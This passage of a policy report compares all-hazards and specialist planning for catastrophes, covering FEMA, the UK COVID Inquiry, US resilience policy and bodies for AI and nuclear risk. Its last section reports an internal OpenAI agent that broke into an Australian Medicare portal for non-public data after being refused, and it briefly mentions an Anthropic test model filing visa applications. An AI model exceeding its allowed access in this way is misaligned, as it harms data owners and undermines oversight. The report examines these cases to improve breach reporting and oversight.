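After the September 11, 2001, attacks, Congress moved FEMA into the new Department of Homeland Security, effective March 2003. In 2004, Roberts thought FEMA had largely escaped the upheaval. Its political leaders had started planning an overhaul to prioritize counterterrorism, then changed their minds. Roberts argued that FEMA's reputation for handling natural disasters had protected it.

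That judgment soon looked too optimistic. In August 2005, Hurricane Katrina devastated parts of Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama, killed more than 1,000 people and scattered survivors across the country. Congress passed the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act in 2006 to fix the failures in preparation and response.

The law's remedies suggest that Congress blamed the way the merger had weakened FEMA more than the number of hazards the agency handled. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026), the law made FEMA a distinct agency again within DHS and restored many responsibilities that the 2002 law creating the department had taken away. It also required federal agencies to keep rosters of trained staff they could deploy and to write detailed operational plans, to which the 2022 Act adds its catastrophe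 annexes. Congress did not narrow FEMA's mission, which still covers natural disasters, terrorism and other man-made disasters.

The evidence is mixed on whether terrorism crowded out hurricanes at FEMA, as nuclear war had in the 1980s. The best available spending figures come from much later. Fortune (2020) reported GAO's finding that in 2019 FEMA assigned more than $1 billion in grants to preparing for terrorism and only $315 million to preparing for natural disasters. But FEMA spent at least $460 billion cleaning up after natural disasters between 2005 and 2019, or about $30 billion a year, so they still dominated its overall spending. The split in the grants may also overstate the neglect, since a radio that a fire department buys for a terrorist attack will also work in a flood.

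At least one weakness that Congress fixed after Katrina had nothing to do with terrorism. In 1993 GAO suggested giving federal agencies explicit authority to prepare when they could see a catastrophe coming, and it lists that proposal as implemented by the 2006 law. Agencies had lacked that explicit authority during both FEMA's most admired period and its years of focus on terrorism.

### Emergencies outside ordinary disaster law

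The strongest evidence that general capacity transfers to new hazards comes from emergencies that FEMA's founders did not have in mind. Most of FEMA's disaster work falls under the Stafford Act, which lets the president declare an emergency or major disaster and release federal aid. Since 1988, the act has defined major disasters as only natural catastrophes and fires, floods and explosions from any cause. Presidents and homeland security secretaries have often called on FEMA for other incidents anyway. In 2022 and 2023, it deployed 11 times to incidents without a Stafford Act declaration.

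The Congressional Research Service examined a series of such incidents from before 2025. The table shows how FEMA and other agencies divided the work in five of them.

| Incident | Other agencies' work | FEMA's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Heat wave and drought, 1980 | Antipoverty and agriculture agencies paid for cooling and farm relief | Coordinated the federal response with the states |
| Year 2000 computer bug, 1998–99 | A presidential council led the national effort | Helped emergency services prepare, and adapted the federal response plan |
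| Ebola, 2014 | Health agencies handled the disease | Planned for spread through Mexico or Central America, and helped set up airport screening |
| Children arriving alone at the southern border, 2021 | The health department took custody of them | Sent more than 100 staff, and helped provide shelter for about 27,000 children |
| Chemical train derailment in Ohio, 2023 | Environmental agencies tested air and water | Sent an incident management team, checked on families and planned long-term recovery |

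FEMA's staff knew how to run a command center, find beds, sign contracts and get a dozen agencies to work from the same plan. Specialists supplied the expertise in viruses, computer code and vinyl chloride, so FEMA's staff did not need it. This is roughly the division of labor that supporters of shared capacity expect, and it worked for both slow and sudden crises.

In the fall of 2001, anthrax sent in letters infected 22 people, five of whom died. FEMA, which handles many kinds of hazard, gave technical help to the US Capitol Police, but it had no formal authority to coordinate the response, and most of the people involved did not know that the federal response plan could help them. For the first few days, the police managed the crisis in the Senate without a proper command structure. The board that oversees them eventually hired an outside consultant to take charge. The Coast Guard, another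 agency with many missions, then set up the command structure.

Conflicting laws can cause similar trouble. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, responders had to work with both a disaster framework led by states and an oil spill plan led by the federal government. Admiral Thad Allen, who led the response, warned that reconciling the two during a major disaster would probably make the response worse. FEMA mostly helped with communications. A general-purpose agency needs clear legal authority before an emergency as much as it needs trained staff.

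COVID-19 was a much larger test. It fell under the Stafford Act, although the act mostly lists storms, earthquakes and similar events. For the first time, a president declared a nationwide emergency under the act without waiting for governors to ask, and an infectious disease qualified as a major disaster for the first time. The declarations covered all 50 states, the District of Columbia, five territories and three tribal nations. FEMA managed the federal response while still dealing with hurricanes and severe storms.

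The Congressional Research Service describes this use of FEMA's resources as unprecedented, but it doesn't estimate how many lives FEMA saved or assess whether the health department would have done better alone. The same limit applies to the smaller cases. The researchers chose incidents in which they already knew that FEMA had helped, and they relied on official documents and congressional testimony. The cases show that presidents of both parties have found FEMA's skills worth borrowing, but not how often its help succeeded.

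Borrowing from FEMA also strains it. As FEMA prepared for the year 2000 bug, it was managing 31 open disasters, and one of its senior officials told the Senate it was "stretched kind of thin." In its budget request for 2025, the department warned that seven years of historic activity could burn out staff and leave FEMA less ready for future disasters. Other agencies can reimburse FEMA for its help, but money does not quickly replace an experienced incident manager. The problem here was that everyone called on FEMA, not that one hazard crowded out the rest. A global catastrophe could arrive when its best people were already busy.

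### The wrong pandemic

The director of the UK government's emergency planning secretariat said that other governments regarded the country's risk assessment as a "gold standard," a speaker recalled in a House of Lords debate transcribed by Parallel Parliament (2023). Before COVID-19, officials ranked a pandemic among the gravest risks to the country, but they expected influenza and thought a coronavirus might kill up to 100 people. By the time of the debate in January 2023, COVID-19 had killed about 211,000 people in the UK.

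The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024 and covering preparedness, found that the government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and concentrated on influenza. Jim Shannon MP recalled in a Commons debate that the Inquiry had found "fatal strategic flaws" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Responsibility was also hard to trace. Coussins, who chairs the House of Lords National Resilience Committee, quotes the Inquiry's description of the planning structures as "labyrinthine in their complexity."

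The government had imagined a disaster of this size. Its scenario for an influenza pandemic allowed for up to 750,000 deaths, far more than COVID-19 had caused by 2023. But it had prepared for one kind of pandemic and largely ignored the others, so the crowding out happened within a single hazard. This makes the case weaker evidence against the all-hazards approach than it first appears.

The health department, a specialist body, was responsible for that hazard. A separate pandemic agency staffed by influenza experts could easily have made the same mistake. The UK had assessed many risks together but left most of the planning to individual departments, so its experience with COVID-19 is mainly evidence that a good list of risks does not by itself produce good plans. A plan for any disease that could fill the hospitals would have been more useful than one for influenza, although it could not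 have supplied a test or vaccine for a new virus.

### How the UK government responded

The Inquiry made ten recommendations, including simpler structures, a UK-wide strategy, regular pandemic exercises and an independent statutory body to oversee preparedness. The UK Government's *UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) reports progress on each. Ministers accepted that the most far-reaching emergencies, such as a pandemic or a national power cut, need stronger central direction. The Cabinet Office now leads planning for each of these emergencies jointly with the responsible department.

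The government refused to go further by moving the work out of the departments. It argued that the departments know their own sectors, and that duplicating their responsibilities at the center would leave people unsure whom to contact. In a national power cut, for example, the energy department would work with the grid operator to restore electricity, other departments would deal with the effects on hospitals and schools, and the Cabinet Office would coordinate the whole response. This arrangement is a compromise between an all-hazards agency and a set of specialist bodies.

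Ministers also decided against a single UK-wide strategy. They thought it would be unwieldy because Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run many of their own services, and they thought existing plans already covered what the Inquiry wanted. But they agreed to hold large national exercises every year from 2026 to 2030, and to publish the lessons unless there was a good reason not to, such as national security. They also agreed that outsiders should scrutinize the work more.

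Some of this has been slow. The government promised to publish, by the end of 2025, what it expects of each lead department, but the Cabinet Office's *Lead Government Department Expectations Set* (2026) did not come out until November 26, 2026.

Ten days earlier, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee, a group of 12 peers, had published a much less favorable account. *Are we ready?* (2026) called the government complacent and the country underprepared. It found that most plans deal with one emergency at a time, such as a cyberattack or a power cut, and do not allow for several at once or for one that sets off another. The UK has dozens of committees, strategies and frameworks with "resilience" in the title, but most of them don't connect with the others, which results in a lot of duplication and little consistency.

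This seems to conflict with the government's progress report, which had marked the recommendation for a simpler structure as closed in June 2025. The two may describe different levels of the system. Ministers could cite the single Cabinet committee on resilience that the prime minister set up in 2024. The peers also looked at regions, councils and companies, where a simpler structure at the top helps little if local planners can't tell which strategy to follow.

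The peers' evidence on supplies shows what planning for each hazard separately can miss. The UK imports 80% of the active ingredient for its penicillin antibiotics from China, and its last antibiotic factory closed in 2025. A war, a pandemic or a trade dispute could each interrupt those imports. A department that studied only one of these dangers might not think a factory worth the money, but the case for one looks stronger after counting all three.

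The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's main proposal was a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, supported by a senior official as chief resilience officer. UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), which summarizes the committee's recommendations, also calls for the single national strategy that ministers had declined to write. The committee wants the prime minister to report to Parliament on resilience every year, and wants companies and public services to be required to test routinely how they would cope with a crisis.

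A dedicated minister would have a broad mandate but no floods department or health service to run, so routine work would be less likely to displace preparation. But the minister might have little power over colleagues with much larger budgets. The committee's findings describe how the system is organized, and no real emergency has yet tested whether its proposals would work better.

### Few cases and no controls

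We can't observe how Andrew or COVID-19 would have gone under a different set of agencies. The closest before-and-after comparison is between Camille and Andrew, two hurricanes that Roberts considers similar. Camille killed more than 250 people on the Gulf Coast in 1969, before FEMA existed, while Andrew killed 36. But Roberts credits the improvement to the growth of emergency management as a profession, much of it in state and local government. Andrew also missed the center of Miami, which may have kept its death toll down.

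The effects of the reforms are also hard to separate from those of other events at the time. Witt adopted the all-hazards approach as federal disaster spending was climbing, and FEMA lost its independence as terrorism became the country's main fear. Supporters of broad mandates can credit the approach for the good years and blame terrorism for the bad ones, while skeptics can point out that FEMA did best when its mandate was broad mostly in name.

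None of these disasters was a global catastrophe by the common threshold of 10% of the world's population. COVID-19 came closest, but power stations, farms and governments kept working. Andrew disabled the local responders, much as the 2022 Act directs planners to expect, but only in one part of a rich country. The rest of the United States could send food, tents and nearly 20,000 troops. The Act also directs planners to assume that the military can't help much, and FEMA has never had to manage a disaster under that condition.

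## Should governments plan for all hazards or only for the largest measured risks?

Since March 2025, the US government has been moving away from all-hazards planning to spend money where the measured risk is greatest. The White House has a good case that federal aid goes to too many small disasters. Its case against all-hazards planning is weaker, because officials can't identify the largest risks without comparing all of them, and nuclear war and AI are among the hardest to measure. The government has not published the risk register it would use to measure the risks, and FEMA has lost thousands of staff in the meantime.

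### The administration's argument

The US move from an all-hazards approach to a "risk-informed" one began with *Executive Order 14239*, which President Trump signed on March 18, 2025. Trump told the national security adviser to publish a resilience strategy, coordinate work on a National Risk Register, and review federal policies on critical infrastructure, continuity of government and disaster response, then recommend how to make the change. The policies under review include the 2011 directive that led to the National Preparedness Goal.

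The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) came out in June 2026, about a year late. It declares that the all-hazards approach "has reached the limit of its utility." The document is a short statement of principles, and its argument comes down to four claims:

- Public money is limited, and disasters keep costing taxpayers more.
- A "one-size-fits-all" approach to preparedness wastes that money.
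- The government can measure risks and should invest where the returns are highest.
- States should handle routine disasters, leaving the federal government to deal with events that no state can manage alone.

Governments have limited staff as well as limited money. According to GAO, FEMA was still working on 1,079 declared disasters in June 2026. After Hurricanes Helene and Milton struck the Southeast within two weeks of each other in 2024, only 4% of FEMA's incident management workforce was available to deploy, so the agency would have struggled to respond to a larger disaster.

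But rising costs don't show that all-hazards planning is to blame. Natural disasters have also become more frequent and expensive, and the White House gives no estimate of how much money the existing approach wastes or the new one would save.

### All-hazards planning doesn't require equal spending

A government can assess every hazard and still spend most of its money on a few. GAO notes that the law Congress passed after Hurricane Katrina requires FEMA to develop a "risk-based, all-hazards strategy." FEMA must build the capabilities that many disasters require, along with special ones for the types of incident that pose the greatest risk.

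An all-hazards assessment helps governments set priorities, because they can't identify the three largest of 80 risks without assessing all 80. The UK government assesses dozens of risks together, then writes central plans for the catastrophic ones.

The two approaches can conflict if officials judge each investment against one risk at a time. Suppose a state can afford either flood walls that would prevent $80 million in expected flood losses or an emergency radio network that would prevent $30 million in expected losses from each of four hazards: floods, earthquakes, terrorist attacks and blackouts. The walls look better to an official who considers only floods, but the network is the better choice because it would prevent $120 million in losses across all four hazards. Officials taking a risk-informed approach would also choose the network, as long as they counted all its benefits.

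The administration hasn't fully abandoned the broader approach. The strategy aims to ensure that "no adversary or hazard" can hold the country at risk. The FEMA Review Council, which Trump created to propose reforms, also reaffirmed FEMA's mission to protect the country from "all hazards," according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Disaster Policy Nerds Explain the Good, Bad, and Ugly*.

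The White House also complains that existing policies prepare for isolated emergencies rather than "systemic disruption." Many people who worry about global catastrophes would agree. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee criticized British plans on similar grounds, but proposed a minister with a broad mandate as the remedy.

### Which risks can the government measure?

Hazards that have caused losses many times before, such as floods and hurricanes, are the easiest to quantify, but even for these the resulting tools can fall short. FEMA's National Risk Index, which is separate from the planned register, shows communities their risk from natural disasters. GAO's *Disaster Risk* (2026) found that FEMA had only partly followed leading practices in developing and running the index. The index also doesn't help emergency managers apply the information.

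Nuclear war and AI catastrophes have no comparable record of losses, but a very uncertain risk can still be larger than a well-measured one. Suppose hurricanes cost a country between $50 billion and $70 billion a year. Suppose also that a nuclear war would cost it $100 trillion, and that experts put the chance of one at between 0.1% and 1% a year. The expected annual loss from nuclear war is then between $100 billion and $1 trillion. That range is too wide to set a budget, but even its low end is above the figure for hurricanes. If officials left nuclear war out because the experts disagreed, they would rank the smaller risk first.

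The White House wants officials to quantify risk using realistic assessments rather than "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios." If this rules out only the most unlikely extremes, it is ordinary good practice. The UK register leaves them out too, because planning for the most extreme version of a flood would waste money. But a broader reading could exclude global catastrophes altogether, since they are extreme by definition and most have never happened.

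The strategy doesn't say which reading is correct or give an example of a fantastical scenario. It mentions space weather and "catastrophic incidents" but not nuclear war, and it discusses AI only as a technology to build and use.

The administration's emphasis on returns has an advantage over the UK register, which doesn't estimate the cost of reducing each risk. But the White House also wants clear performance metrics, which could give agencies another reason to favor preparing for floods over preparing for nuclear war.

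### What a standard cost-benefit test supports

Government economists already have a way to value small reductions in the risk of death. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply it to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They conclude that the United States should spend far more on preventing catastrophes, even if it cares only about people alive today.

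They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, a much higher threshold than most researchers use. Based mainly on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, they put the risk from the three sources at 17% or more over the next century, or about 1.85% per decade if spread evenly. An average American would have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

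Shulman and Thornley then consider a package of measures, including vaccine research, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, keeping AI out of nuclear command systems, and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation of its value has three steps:

1. If a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, cutting the risk by 0.1 points saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
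2. At $7 million per life, the low end of the range used by the US Department of Transportation, those lives are worth about $1.27 trillion.
3. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting it by 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The package therefore easily passes the test. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable, its benefits are more than 20 times its cost.

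The weakest part of the argument is the assumed 0.1-point reduction, which is a judgment not based on data. If the reduction were less than about 0.06 points, the package would cost more than it was worth on the cautious assumptions. Shulman and Thornley also assume that a full-scale nuclear war would kill at least 5 billion people, although scientists disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be.

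That objection has less force against the pandemic measures, which account for about 94% of the itemized cost. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have struck about once a century, which implies a chance of about 1% each year. Cutting that chance to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures are projected to cost. This version of the argument relies on the historical record, not on a forecast of an unprecedented event.

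The nuclear and AI measures have no such record, but they are cheap. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for each over the decade. On their cautious assumptions, that $20 billion would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a global catastrophe in the decade by about 1 in 32,000. Nobody could verify such a small change, and experts disagree about whether some of the nuclear measures would help at all. Still, a careful official would need fairly strong evidence that the measures don't work before rejecting them as too expensive.

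### Should states handle ordinary disasters?

The administration argues that states have come to rely on federal money for disasters they could have foreseen. This claim has some independent support. In a May 2026 briefing, the Congressional Research Service noted that both GAO and FEMA had found the damage thresholds for federal rebuilding aid too low.

FEMA compares the cost of a disaster's damage with the state's population. The FEMA Review Council proposed raising the threshold for federal aid from $1.94 to $2.99 in damage per resident, according to the law firm Baker Donelson. For a state of 10 million people, the threshold would rise from about $19 million to $30 million. Supporters say the change would direct federal aid toward truly catastrophic events (National League of Cities, *FEMA Review Council Final Report Signals Major Shift in Federal Disaster Policy*, 2026). Council member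 Kevin Guthrie, who runs emergency management in Florida, wants states to design their own housing programs for survivors, according to WTOP (2026).

Florida has had more practice with hurricanes than other states. Officials told GAO that state and local capabilities vary widely, and that rural areas can struggle even in well-resourced states. The council also wants to reduce the federal share of disaster costs from 75–100% to 50–75%. On a $40 million repair bill, a state that now pays $10 million could have to pay $20 million. The Federation of American Scientists called the proposed transition of two to three years unrealistic, partly because some legislatures, including Texas's, meet only every two years.

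Giving states more responsibility for disasters could help or hurt the response to a global catastrophe. Fifty capable state governments would be harder to disable than one federal agency. But federal staff who handled fewer disasters would get less practice, and DHS must assume in its planning under the 2022 Act that state governments may barely function. The administration's own reasoning supports that planning, because a global catastrophe is the clearest example of an event that no state can manage alone.

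### What has happened since the order

The National Risk Register was due in mid-November 2025. The White House still described it as something to be implemented in June 2026, and searches had found no published register as of early December.

Under the White House order, the register must quantify "natural and malign risks" to national infrastructure, related systems and their users. Officials are supposed to use the results to guide intelligence work, federal budgets, and state and private investment. A nuclear attack clearly fits the order's wording. An AI accident fits less well because it is neither natural nor, in the usual sense, malign. Gradual loss of control to AI might not damage infrastructure at all. Officials could interpret the order broadly enough to include both.

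The FEMA Review Council approved its final report on May 7, 2026. It didn't recommend abolishing FEMA, which Trump had threatened to do, and it dropped a draft proposal to cut the staff in half. Under the council's plan, FEMA would send states a lump sum within 30 days, based on measurements such as wind speed or flood depth, instead of inspecting the damage and reimbursing them for repairs, according to the National Association of Counties' *FEMA review council releases final report recommending sweeping changes*. NSDA's *FEMA Review Council Releases Report* (2026) lists standards for catastrophic planning and exercises among the council's other recommendations. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s FEMA Council Backs Overhaul of Disaster Response* (2026) reported that at least half of the recommendations need action by Congress.

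Supporters expect the changes to speed up aid and reduce paperwork. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said the changes would weaken FEMA and shift "unfunded disaster responsibilities" to states (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on FEMA Review Council Report*, 2026).

Congress is considering a different plan, the FEMA Act of 2025, which would take FEMA out of DHS and make it an independent, cabinet-level agency. The bill as introduced, which the website Bill Sponsor reproduces, keeps the "all hazards" mission and explicitly includes catastrophic incidents. A House committee approved an amended version by 57 votes to 3 in September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fixing Emergency Management for Americans Act of 2025* (2026). That version would remove terrorism from the agency's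 explicit mission but put the FEMA administrator in charge of the federal Nuclear Incident Response Team during disasters. The bill had 87 cosponsors from both parties by the end of June 2026. It had no Senate companion in July, and searches have found no House floor vote since.

The largest changes so far are in FEMA's workforce. More than 4,300 employees left in fiscal year 2025, 55% more than the year before. FEMA averaged about 25,100 employees that year and had about 21,000 in April 2026. GAO found that the agency had made its cuts without analyzing whether enough staff would remain to carry out its mission, including its legal duties. FEMA also rescinded its strategic plan in 2025. Four people led the agency between January 2025 and July 2026, none of them confirmed by the Senate.

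Some of these problems are older, as FEMA was already about 35% short of the staff it needed at the start of fiscal year 2022. DHS accepted GAO's recommendations and has reversed part of the cuts. In May 2026, officials offered jobs back to on-call disaster workers whose contracts FEMA had declined to renew in January (Government Executive 2026). A hiring freeze with exceptions for essential jobs also ended that month. But ASIS International reported that the reserve of DHS staff who can help FEMA in a large disaster had shrunk from 600 in 2025 to 240 for the 2026 hurricane season.

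The administration has also been inconsistent about investing in resilience. In April 2025 it canceled the Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities program, a major source of grants for reducing damage before disasters happen. It reinstated the program in March 2026, after several states sued. The program now favors ready-to-build construction projects, which may deliver results sooner but gives less support to early planning.

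### An agency still bound by the 2022 Act

An executive order can't repeal a statute, and Trump's order expressly preserves agencies' existing legal authority. The 2022 Act therefore still requires DHS and FEMA to write the catastrophe strategy and prepare the next assessment, which must list even very unlikely threats, including those the White House considers far-fetched.

A short-staffed agency will probably put the president's priorities ahead of a law that sets no penalty for delay. FEMA also no longer has a strategic plan to show where this work ranks. The Post-Katrina Act bars the Secretary of Homeland Security from substantially reducing FEMA's capabilities. In *Administration's Arbitrary, Unlawful Cuts to FEMA Funding and Staff Threaten American Communities*, Grawert and Abazajian (2026) argue that the staff cuts and grant cancellations far exceed the president's authority. But a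 court order restoring staff would not necessarily assign any of them to work on nuclear war or AI.

The FEMA Act could complicate the work further. The 2022 Act gives DHS and FEMA shared duties, which are easier to coordinate while FEMA is part of DHS. If FEMA became independent, Congress would need to clarify who was responsible for finishing the strategy.

The planned register could help. The White House must revise it at least every four years, while the 2022 Act requires a new assessment only every ten years. If the register included a range of expert estimates for nuclear war and AI, the administration would have the numbers it wants, and Congress would have some of the estimates missing from the first assessment.

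## Should AI and nuclear risk have their own institutions?

AI and nuclear risk both need specialist bodies, because preventing either catastrophe takes technical skill and legal powers that a general disaster agency doesn't have. But specialists can't ration fuel or give orders to other departments, so a central office has to connect them with the people who can. The United States and the United Kingdom have parts of such a system. The nuclear parts are mostly old and backed by law, while the AI parts are new and depend heavily on voluntary cooperation from companies.

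### Four designs

A government could assign these risks to an all-hazards agency such as FEMA, a coordinating office close to the president or prime minister, specialist bodies, or an independent advisory panel. The table gives a rough judgment of how each design usually performs.

| | All-hazards agency | Coordinating office | Specialist body | Advisory panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Broad, thin on any one hazard | Mostly borrowed | Deep | Deep but part-time |
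| Speed | Fast in familiar disasters | Fast if the leader is paying attention | Fast within its field | Slow |
| Authority over other departments | Weak | The strongest of the four, if the leader backs it | Weak outside its field | None |
| Access to secrets | Partial | Good for government secrets | Good for nuclear, uncertain for AI | Limited |
| Independence | Low | Very low | Varies with the law | High |
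| Durability | High, because disasters keep happening | Low without a statute | Varies with the law and the budget | Varies with the law |

Governments own most nuclear secrets, so they can decide which officials see them. But much of the important information about AI is in companies' private test results and computer logs. A security clearance doesn't give officials access to those, so they need either the company's consent or a legal power to obtain them.

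Independence is hard to combine with authority. An office that gives orders on the president's behalf can't easily publish a report criticizing the president, and a panel independent enough to do so has no power to give orders. Requiring the government to respond to an independent panel helps a little. Britain's Climate Change Committee, which Parliament created in 2008, reports on the government's progress every year, and ministers have to reply, though they can reject its advice.

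### AI bodies with skill but little power

The UK government set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, originally as the AI Safety Institute. Its researchers test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The government gave it no legal power to demand access to a model or stop a company from releasing one, so the institute had to rely on agreements with developers.

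Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency and also began without such powers. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and gave it a new emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. No statute fixed the institute's mission at the time, so the administration could make these changes without Congress's approval.

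In June 2026, President Trump gave national security agencies another way to examine AI models before release. Companies can choose to give the agencies early access to the models with the strongest cyber capabilities (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The agencies can't approve or block a launch.

Trump announced a more senior body on October 4, the Super Intelligence Force, named after the administration's preferred term for AI. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Clayton chairs the group, and its other leaders are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and the director of the agency that manages the federal civil service. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff.

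The task force is a coordinating office for a single hazard, and so far it has acted quickly. By October 13 it had told AI companies to report and fix any rogue behavior immediately, after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies. Two days later the task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI.

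The leaders have divided up the work, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael of the Pentagon will build a reporting system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and "jailbreaks," tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Clayton and the national cyber director will run a working group on the voluntary accord that AI executives signed in September.

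The task force also commissioned a risk report from the president's science advisers. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models. Nuclear war is not one of them, though the advisers could discuss the use of AI in nuclear command under the third.

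On December 3, the task force and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) set deadlines for the accord's commitments. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will introduce technical controls. The White House said one purpose of the controls is "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

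These are useful steps, but a company could meet the auditor deadline just by signing a contract. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The task force's 120 days end around February 12, less than two weeks after the January deadline, so its leaders will have little time to learn whether the new standards work.

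The task force is also expected to promote AI. Trump wants it to keep America ahead in the technology, and Clayton has said it will prevent overregulation while assessing the risks, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Its members did not discuss new laws or rules at their first official meeting. The FTC can already investigate companies that deceive consumers, so the group has some legal power to draw on. But its role in promoting AI would make it awkward for the task force to decide that a popular American product is too dangerous to release.

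### Nuclear bodies with more power over part of the problem

Nuclear specialists have much firmer legal powers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civil reactors, inspects them and can order them to shut down. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, maintains the country's warheads and sends out experts when someone finds or loses radioactive material. Congress created both, so a president can't abolish either by executive order. The commission's independence has limits, though. Trump dismissed one of its members in June 2025.

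These powers work well against accidents and theft, but neither agency can stop two other countries from fighting or decide whether the United States uses its own weapons. Preventing nuclear war is mostly the job of presidents, diplomats and military commanders. A nuclear specialist can advise them but can't regulate them the way an inspector regulates a power plant.

A bill in Congress addresses one narrow part of prevention, which is making sure that governments can reach and understand one another. Representatives William Keating, a Democrat, and Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8086* (2026) in March. It would establish a National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in the State Department, reporting to the under secretary for arms control. The center would:

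- exchange the notifications that arms control and confidence-building agreements require, 24 hours a day
- translate messages and pass them to the right federal agencies, with alerts when a message is urgent
- keep at least one linguist on duty who can handle both Mandarin and Russian and understands arms control
- write a protocol for working with other agencies
- help foreign governments with the technical side of their own systems

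The State Department opened a center of this kind in 1988, under an agreement with the Soviet Union, so the bill would mostly give existing work a firmer legal basis. That would make the work harder for a future secretary of state to cut. However, the bill provides no money and doesn't require the center to estimate the chance of nuclear war or plan for its effects. The center would also have fewer notifications to exchange if rival governments let their agreements lapse.

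The under secretary could assign the center other duties, including serving as a hotline for AI emergencies, so officials would not have to set up a new channel during a crisis.

### A coordinator for natural hazards only

Another bill would put a coordinator much closer to the president. U.S. Representative Scott Peters's *National Coordination on Adaptation and Resilience for Security Act of 2026* (2026), known as NCARS, would have the president choose a member of the National Security Council staff as Chief Resilience Officer. The officer would coordinate federal work on natural hazards and write a National Resilience Strategy within two years.

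The officer would have more authority over other departments than DHS has under the 2022 Act. If the officer asked an agency to join a working group, the agency's head would have to agree in writing within 60 days and supply the necessary staff and resources. But under the bill the agency head would decide how much was necessary, after consulting the officer, so a reluctant agency could send one junior employee. The 60-day deadline is also far too long for an emergency, though it is reasonable for help with a strategy.

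The work would also be easier for outsiders to check. The officer would have to publish drafts of the strategy and take public comments for 60 days, and GAO would assess progress within two years of each version. An advisory council of up to 24 members would include 20 from outside the federal government. But the officer would appoint its members and chair it, so it would be a weak critic of the officer's decisions.

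NCARS leaves out nuclear war and AI. The Office of Rep. Scott Peters' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the bill's definition of natural hazards as broad, but the examples are hazards such as wildfire, desertification and biodiversity loss. Some of the work would still help with nuclear and AI risks, since the strategy must consider how damage spreads through energy, transportation, communication and supply systems. Congress could widen the definition with a short amendment. Unless the amendment also reserved staff for rarer dangers, hurricanes and wildfires might take up most of the officer's time, as they tend to in any office with a broad mandate.

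The officer's authority would end after ten years or when GAO delivered its third report, whichever came first. Under the bill's timetable, both would happen at about the same time.

The UK already has a permanent coordinator in the Cabinet Office. In a severe emergency, ministers meet in its briefing rooms, known as COBR, to make decisions. The Cabinet Office depends on departments for most of its technical knowledge, so it may have no way to find out that an AI model has become dangerous unless the technology department tells it.

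### Who would hear about an AI breach?

An incident in Australia shows how much it matters who tells whom. In June 2026, someone at OpenAI asked an internal AI agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public files.

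Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct how the Australian government learned of the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On September 10, it emailed an address for public security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Nobody there noticed the email until the next afternoon. The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

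| Delay | Days | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's record of it | Up to 54 | Better monitoring inside the company, checked by auditors |
| From that record to the email | At least 29 | A legal deadline for reporting |
| From the email to the central offices and the AI institute | 9 | A staffed contact point, and a rule about whom to tell |

The prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. The government received no message for the first 83 days, so even the best coordinating office could have saved at most nine days. A law requiring companies to report a breach within three days of discovering it could have saved at least 26. The longest delay came before OpenAI had recorded the breach, and only the company, or someone with access to its logs, could have shortened it.

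Australia had a specialist body, but OpenAI did not send the email there. Testing a model before release might not have helped either, because this was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. To catch a case like this, a specialist body would need the right to inspect how companies use AI internally, not just to test finished products.

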